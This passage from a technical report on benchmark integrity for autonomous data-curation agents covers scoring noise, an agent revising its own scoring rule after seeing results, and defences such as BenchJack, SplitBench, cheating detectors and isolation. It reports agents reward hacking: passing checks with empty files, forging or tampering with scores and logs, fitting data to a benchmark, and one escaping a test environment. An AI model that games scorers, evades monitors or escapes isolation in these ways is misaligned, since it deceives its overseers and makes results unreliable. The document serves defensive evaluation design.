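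The contamination check compared only pictures, so it could not find copies of the 2,224 ScienceQA questions that have no picture. The pool includes a source derived from ScienceQA, with 6,781 distinct examples. These presumably come from the benchmark's training portion, but a picture check can't confirm that. Any leak would have raised the baseline's score too, because the baseline drew on the same pool, but a recipe that repeated this source would have gained more.

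The team trained one baseline and generally ran each recipe once, so the noise between runs is uncertain. The agent did measure how much scores varied between late checkpoints of the same run. On ScienceQA the standard deviation was about four points, five times what the limited number of questions would explain. Experiment 5's lead of 1.6 points on the repaired test is much smaller than that. However, the agent apparently measured this before the repair, so some of the variation may have come from small changes in a reply's layout that made the grader accept or reject it.

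A calculation in the agent's logbook implies that the overall score has a noise level of about 0.8%. Experiment 5 scored 4.9% above the baseline by the agent's own scoring rule, and noise of that size can't explain the gap, even though Experiment 5 was picked as the best of 19 runs. The lead is therefore probably real on these ten benchmarks, but the ranking of the better recipes is much less certain.

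The agent sometimes drew firmer conclusions than this allows. Experiment 10 used the same sources in the same proportions as experiment 5, but with 3 million rows repeated 3.66 times instead of more than 8.3 million distinct examples. It scored 3.6% above the baseline. From this one pair of runs, which differed by 1.3 points, the agent concluded that the number of distinct examples hardly mattered. *VLM data autoresearch · 20 completed runs*, a map of how the recipes descended from one another, notes that several ideas that looked promising in one recipe failed in another. It also warns against reading much into small differences, because the last run reordered almost the same ingredients and got a considerably different result.

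Drugov and colleagues describe the baseline as the strongest mixture they found after more than 200,000 H100 hours of work. But nobody gave a researcher the agent's budget of 11,000 hours to tune a mixture for this model, training length and set of ten benchmarks. The experiment shows that the agent improved on a good default, but not whether a person with the same budget would have done better.

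### Two scoring rules, two winners

Drugov and colleagues deliberately did not tell the agent how to combine the benchmark results into one score. For their own tracking they averaged the ten benchmarks at a single checkpoint, and by that rule experiment 5 won. The agent settled on a different rule, using 11 measures:

A = mean over the 11 measures of (average score at steps 14,000, 15,000 and 16,000) / (baseline score at step 16,000)

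Experiment 11 won under this rule. It repeated scarce data, moved from long answers to short ones, and kept only the two thirds of each image source whose text best matched the pictures. Experiment 5 is 6.8% above the baseline under the team's rule but 4.9% above under the agent's.

The agent's rule reduces noise by averaging three checkpoints, and it holds the agent's own runs to a stricter standard by comparing that average with the baseline's best single checkpoint. But it counts MME twice, and it gives more weight to benchmarks on which the baseline did badly, so a one-point gain counts twice as much where the baseline scored 38% as where it scored 76%. Both rules are defensible, but with one run per recipe, neither can establish which mixture is better.

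The agent changed its rule five times. It began by averaging all 19 numbers from the evaluation, ten of which came from just two benchmarks, MMStar and ChartQA. After experiment 4, it switched to averaging the 11 measures from step 12,000 onwards. It later moved the starting step to 13,000, then to 14,000, back to 13,000 after experiment 11, and to 14,000 again after experiment 13.

The first change corrected an obvious imbalance, but the later ones are harder to justify. There is no sign that the agent was trying to favour a particular run. Each session started afresh from the files, and different sessions may have interpreted the same evidence differently. But each new rule adopted after seeing results makes it more likely that the winning run came out ahead by chance. Drugov and colleagues applied the final rule to all 19 runs, which makes the last comparison consistent, but the agent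 had already used the earlier rules to decide which recipes to develop further.

*A real run, a narrow result* recommends fixing the main measure and a held-out final test before the first expensive run, while leaving the agent free to explore with other measures. That seems right. Anyone can check whether a grader has rejected a correct "B", so it is reasonable to fix the grader during the search. Whether to count MME once or twice is a choice that people should make before they know which run it favours.

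### Who may question the scorer

An agent with no access to the scorer can't study its weaknesses. But at Hugging Face, such an agent could not have found the blank-line fault in the code, and might have done many more 38-hour training runs trying to work around it.

Read-only access led to the repair, but it also has drawbacks. The agent used what it read to fit the mixture to MME. In Thaman's experiments, the DeepSeek agent read a checking script and learned that an empty model file would pass. Drugov and colleagues point out that their agent could also have copied test questions and attached them to different images. This didn't affect their results, because no mixture included data from the annotation program.

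A compromise is to let the agent read the scoring code and the model's graded replies to practice questions, while the official questions stay hidden. The blank-line fault would show up in any multiple-choice practice set marked by the same code. To avoid a surprise like the one in MME, the organisers could accurately describe what the benchmark tests.

An agent that finds a fault can report it or produce data that exploit it. Exploiting it raises the score immediately, while a report needs someone to act on it. *ImpossibleBench* tested whether agents would cheat less if they could ask for human intervention, which ended the run. On one set of software repairs, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In a data search, a report should not end the run, because an honest agent would then lose its remaining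 rounds.

Someone also has to answer the agent's reports of problems. At Hugging Face, the agent asked in three rounds for a person to change the annotation program, then noticed that the file was not locked and changed it itself, adding nine tests. The rules allowed this because the program was not used in scoring. If the grader is locked and nobody answers, the agent can only keep submitting data to a faulty test. Repeated attempts can also increase cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

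People should approve each repair before it takes effect, because agents also make mistakes when they audit. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that having five models audit 50 complex tasks costs under $15, but cautions that experts must review the findings. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For example, a ScienceQA parser that took the first letter of any reply would read "A plant needs light" as option A. Reviewers can catch this by checking a sample of the replies whose marks the repair would change.

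Once approved, the repair has to apply to every run. If the team had regraded only experiment 5, that run's lead over the baseline on ScienceQA would have been 8.4 points (77.6% against 69.2%) instead of 1.6. Regrading takes little compute compared with training, especially if the harness has saved the model's replies. The old scores should remain available under a version number. Similarly, when Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026, it corrected 135 problems, removed 12, and kept the first version available (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

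Even correct repairs can favour the agent that proposes them. An agent studying its model's failures will mostly find right answers that the grader rejects, and has little reason to look for wrong answers that the grader accepts. If it reports only the rejected right answers, each repair may be justified, but together the repairs may still favour its own model's way of answering. The organisers can counter this by having people, or an agent whose own score is not at stake, also audit a sample of accepted answers.

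## Checking the boundary before, during and after a run

A faulty parser can distort scores even when nobody tries to cheat. Organisers have to attack their own benchmark before the first run to find out what a determined agent could do, keep the agent away from the scorer while it works, and check the result afterwards. With an audit, organisers can find and close an opening before any agent uses it. Records from the run can show whether an agent used one that the audit missed.

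### Listing what the score depends on

The organisers start the audit by listing everything that can change the score. In a data-curation benchmark, this includes the starting weights, the training code and its libraries, the test questions and answer key, the parser, any judge model, the results file and the logs. For each item, they check whether the agent can read it or write to it. For example, an agent with write access to the answer key could tamper with it, and read access alone could leak the answers.

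Settings inside a submission are easy to overlook. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical proof task whose checker ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the agent's project from scratch. But the agent's files contained a setting that turned off part of the checker, so an invalid proof received full marks. The PostTrainBench agent that changed its model's architecture name exploited a similar weakness.

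*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for this stage. One item is to run an agent that returns only empty answers, since any task where it scores above zero has a scoring fault. In a data-curation benchmark, organisers could submit a training set with the answers shuffled among the questions. A model trained on it learns the answer format but little else, so its score indicates how much an agent could gain from format alone. Organisers could also submit test questions with one word changed, to see whether the text-overlap audit stops them.

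### BenchJack

A person has to work through a checklist again for every benchmark and every new version. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues released BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit and attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the evaluation works and where the scorer handles anything an evaluated agent controls. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as poor isolation, answers within the agent's reach, and scorers that accept unreliable output. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an agent in a normal run, and it must raise the score without doing the tasks.

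BenchJack examined ten popular agent benchmarks covering software, web browsing, desktop work and similar tasks. It reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. The scores are firmer evidence than the number of flaws, because running an exploit proves that it works, while many of the reported flaws may do little harm on their own. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole leaderboard meaningless.

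SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing software, had a flaw of this kind. Its harness applies the agent's patch inside a container, runs the tests there, and accepts the results. It restores the official test files before testing but leaves other files that the patch has added. The testing software loads some of these automatically, so a submission can change the reported results. Restoring more files would stop a particular exploit, but the harness would still rely on results produced in a container the submission can alter.

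The repairs confirmed that the problem was one of design. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and the original exploits then almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

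On the four benchmarks where patching worked better, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means BenchJack found no further exploit, but another attacker might. Zheng and colleagues tested BenchJack's coverage against exploits from recorded agent runs. Over five scans per task, it found every link in 94% of the exploits on one benchmark, but only 25% and 23% on two others. Their own scanner did so for between 77% and 100%. They had turned off BenchJack's exploit-building stage, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a clean automated audit as proof of safety.

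### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The remedy for the SWE-bench flaw is to compute the score somewhere the submission cannot affect. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) introduces SplitBench, which does this for coding tasks. The agent works in one environment. SplitBench copies its files into a fresh environment, runs the code on test inputs there, and sends the outputs to a separate grader, which alone holds the expected answers. If a task requires the expression "abcdef"[::2] to produce "ace", the test environment returns whatever the code produced and the grader compares it with "ace", so a false report that the test passed has no effect.

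SplitBench converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and the new grader agreed with the original on 98.7% of submissions. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks written during the conversion. SplitBench accepted none, because a converted task had to reject its attacks before it could enter the study.

In a later, more informative trial, Houlamy and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the grading code, without the expected answers, and told it to pass without solving the tasks. SplitBench rejected 126 of 168 completed attempts, or 75%. Most of the others passed because the original tests were too weak. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a data set, but the test only checked whether the right number appeared somewhere in the file. In one attempt, the agent wrote down every number below ten million. No attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself.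 However, the instructions forbade the agent from trying to escape its container or attack the network controls, so the trial did not test those defenses.

Separation is easier in a data-curation benchmark because the harness never needs to run the agent's code. The harness can train the model on one machine, collect the model's replies, and score them on another. RSIBench-Data runs training, serving and evaluation on separate services. The agent needs the candidate pool, which the harness can mount read-only, and a way to submit data and receive scores.

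The submission should be plain text in a fixed format, or a list of row numbers, with limits on the number of rows and the file size. Some file formats can carry code that runs when a program opens them. In several cases that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, the scorer opened such a file from the agent, which gave the agent a chance to act during scoring. Plain data can also do damage if a program uses it without checking it. One of the SplitBench graders set aside memory according to a number in the submission, so a huge number could have crashed the machine. When malformed data cause a crash, the harness should record a failed submission. BenchJack found that MLE-bench caught grading errors and returned an empty score, which later code did not treat as a failure.

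Plain text also doesn't protect a judge model. An agent could write training examples that teach the model being trained to end every reply with a sentence assuring the judge that the answer is correct. Stripping such sentences would help, as would comparing the judge's marks with exact answers where these exist.

The agent may need internet access or a paid model, but it doesn't need the credentials for either. In SplitBench, a relay outside the workspace adds the credentials to each request and by default forwards only requests for text from the model. A second program restricts the agent to a list of approved sites. It can check which site the agent contacts but not what the agent does there, so the agent could still look up answers on an approved site.

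Zheng and colleagues used 178 sets of task files and 419 recorded exploits to estimate how much different forms of isolation would have prevented. Running the scorer in a separate environment would have removed between 82% and 95% of the exposed cases in each of four categories: seeing hidden material, changing trusted files, slipping extra files into the scoring, and forging the score. Making task files read-only would have removed only a third of the cases in which agents could change trusted files. Blocking the network would have removed only 2% of the cases it could affect, but most of these exploits were local. Network limits probably matter more in data curation, where agents could download public tests.

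No form of isolation helped when the scorer treated a failure as a pass or accepted work that missed the purpose of the task. Half of the agents' first attempts to cheat came after 60% of the run had passed, so the harness has to keep recording throughout. It should write its logs outside the workspace, where the agent can't edit or delete them.

### Checks on the finished result

After a run, the quickest check is to compare the hashes of protected files with those recorded at the start, though this misses replacements made only in memory. The next check is to score the submitted model with an untouched copy of the scorer in a clean environment. Neither check shows how the agent obtained the model.

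Retraining from the submitted data can. If the agent secretly trained for longer or started from a stronger checkpoint, the organisers' model will score lower than the agent's. Some difference is normal. Suppose two trainings on the same data vary as much as the random draws in Curation-Bench did, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

√2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42,

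and a gap has to exceed about 0.8 points before it is surprising at the 95% level. A score that the agent picked as its best of ten will also tend to fall on retraining, so a drop is not in itself evidence of cheating.

To find copied test questions, which retraining leaves in place, the organisers have to search the training set and read the trajectory.

### How well detectors work

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI attempted 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the tests. One detector looked for changes to the test files, another ran tests that the agents had not seen, and the third was a language model that read the finished program. People reviewed the flagged cases.

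| Detector | Runs | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-edit detection | 462 | One edit and five deletions, none of which raised a score | Answers written directly into the program |
| Held-out tests | 462 | 14 flags: seven hacks, three partial solutions and four honest mistakes | Some hacks and partial solutions that passed every test |
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 | Three false alarms | Two of 12 known hacks |

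The judge did best. On problems with clear instructions and correct tests, it missed no known hack and raised one false alarm. Its only two misses were on problems with a faulty test, where the agents had written programs to match the test's wrong answer. The judge couldn't see the tests and probably mistook the result for an honest error.

With only 12 hacks, a miss rate of two in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 48%. The reviewers also did not check every unflagged run, so there may be hacks that no detector found. Short contest programs are easy to judge because the whole hack is usually visible in one file. Gabor and colleagues note that judges did much worse in *ImpossibleBench* on larger software projects, and that METR's judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% here.

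That difference matters when cheating is rare. Suppose 1,000 runs include eight hacks, and a judge catches five out of every six hacks. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will flag about seven hacks and ten honest runs. At 4.6%, it will flag about 46 honest runs. In either case, most of the flagged runs are honest, so a person has to check each one.

The evidence available to the judge also matters. Zheng and colleagues compared a detector that read only the agent's transcript with a system that also used records from the host computer, such as which files reached the scorer. The transcript detector was right 36% of the time. The other system classified 126 of 144 runs and was right about 96% of those, though it wrongly flagged three honest runs. They chose tasks that required evidence from the run, which made detection from the transcript harder. But calling all 144 runs honest would have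 been right 58% of the time, so missing evidence can't fully explain the 36%. A reviewer of data-curation runs should at least have the submitted data, the download records and the file-access logs alongside the agent's notes.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, offers a sensible procedure for such reviews. Language models read every run, and people check each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. A run counts as an exploit attempt only if its commands show an intent to exploit, and blocked or reversed attempts also count. The released audit lists 11 borderline cases separately so that readers can judge them for themselves.

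### Planted opportunities

Another approach is to plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (May 2026) did this with 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship. They added a simulated file system that contained the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or files for reading or altering the opponent's instructions, depending on the game. Every action passed through their software, so fixed rules could detect the planted hacks without a judge.

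Across 12 models, the average hack rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate for one kind of hack did not reliably predict low rates for the others. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug in 28% of trials. In separate experiments, hack rates generally rose with game difficulty, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them. In repeated games of Wordle, an agent that had opened the solution once almost always did so again.

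The rules reliably detect the planted action, but not why the agent took it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. In the main comparison, they also hadn't told the agents that other files were off limits, so some of these "hacks" may have been reasonable exploration.

A data-curation benchmark could avoid much of this doubt by planting a file of invented test questions that exist nowhere else. If those questions appeared in the training set, that would show the agent had copied them, though opening the file would prove little. The check would miss an agent that found the real questions elsewhere and copied nothing from the planted file.

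### What to do with a flagged run

Suppose an agent completes ten sessions on the main Curation-Bench task. It works honestly in eight, averaging 33.7, and reviewers confirm that it cheated in the other two. The untrained model scores 28.8. The agent's overall average depends on how the organisers treat the two sessions in which it cheated.

| Treatment | Average | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Score of zero | 27.0 | Puts the agent below the untrained model |
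| Base-model score | 32.7 | Penalises cheating only mildly when honest gains are small |
| Exclusion | 33.7 | Cheating costs nothing |
| Rerun | About 33.7 if the new runs are honest | Gives the agent more chances to cheat unnoticed |

Excluding runs in which an agent cheated can even help that agent when a benchmark has several tasks. If agents cheat more on hard tasks, as they did in the text games, the average of the remaining runs comes mostly from easier tasks.

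Reruns and exclusion also increase the share of undetected cheating among the accepted scores. If an agent cheats with probability p and reviewers miss a fraction m of the cases, that share is

pm / (1 − p(1 − m)).

If an agent cheats in half its runs and one case in six is missed, undetected cheating makes up 14% of the runs that remain after flagged runs are removed. If flagged runs stay in the average with a fixed score, undetected cheating makes up only 8% of all runs.

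The best default for a confirmed violation seems to be the base model's score, which PostTrainBench uses. It gives the agent no credit for improvement, without implying that the agent made the model worse. A zero may deter more, but it would severely penalise an agent that was wrongly accused. If the violation happened partway through a session, the organisers should also discard the later rounds, since the agent may have used what it gained.

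Reruns are better suited to equipment failures. In SplitBench, such a failure invalidates an attempt, which then gets no verdict, while a crash inside the test environment counts against the submission. Houlamy and colleagues also recommend using trajectory reviews to inform a person's decision, not to change a score automatically, because the agent writes its own transcript and could mislead a monitor. Zheng and colleagues report the score and the integrity verdict separately, and use "inconclusive" when the evidence is missing or contradictory. Publishing both shows readers how well an agent did and how often it cheated.

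### The boundary as deployed

Whether an agent can reach the scorer depends on the software, permissions and passwords in use, even if a diagram shows the scorer on a separate machine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 tried to trick a scorer into accepting cheats and to tamper with logs. On 19 July, agents escaped a test environment and, in a separate incident, tampered with OpenAI's cloud systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the activity targeted the company's automated evaluation systems but did not affect the records reviewed.

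Organisers should therefore test the running system from inside the agent's workspace. Before each batch of runs, a short script can try to write to protected files, contact a blocked address and find stored credentials. Every attempt should fail. The script tests only known routes, so organisers still need to update software and keep logs on another machine.

The table brings together the routes to an undeserved score, with the controls and evidence for each.

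| Route | Control | Evidence left behind | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing preprocessing or training | The harness trains from the submitted data | Training log and score after retraining | Data that suit only this training recipe |
| Starting from a stronger model | The harness supplies the weights | Hash of the starting weights | Outside knowledge from a teacher or rewriter |
| Editing the scorer, its libraries or the results | A pristine copy in a clean environment | Changed hashes, or a gap between reported and official scores | Faults in the pristine copy |
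| Hiding code in a submission | Plain text in a fixed format, with size limits | The rejected file | Bugs in the software that reads it, and text that sways a judge |
| Reading the test files | Test files on a separate machine | File-access and network logs | Questions the agent's own model has memorised |
| Training on test items | A cleaned pool and submission by row number, or an overlap audit | The archived training set | Reworded items |
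| Fitting data to repeated scores | A held-out benchmark | Score history, and the gap between visible and held-out gains | Fitting to a shared format or judge |
| Exploiting a mistake in the scorer | Practice questions and repairs approved by people | Saved replies, with old and new marks | Mistakes nobody has found |
| Misusing the network or credentials | Approved sites, and a relay that holds the keys | Request logs | Misuse of an approved site |
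| Escaping the workspace | Updated isolation software, tested from inside | Logs on another machine | Unknown flaws in that software |
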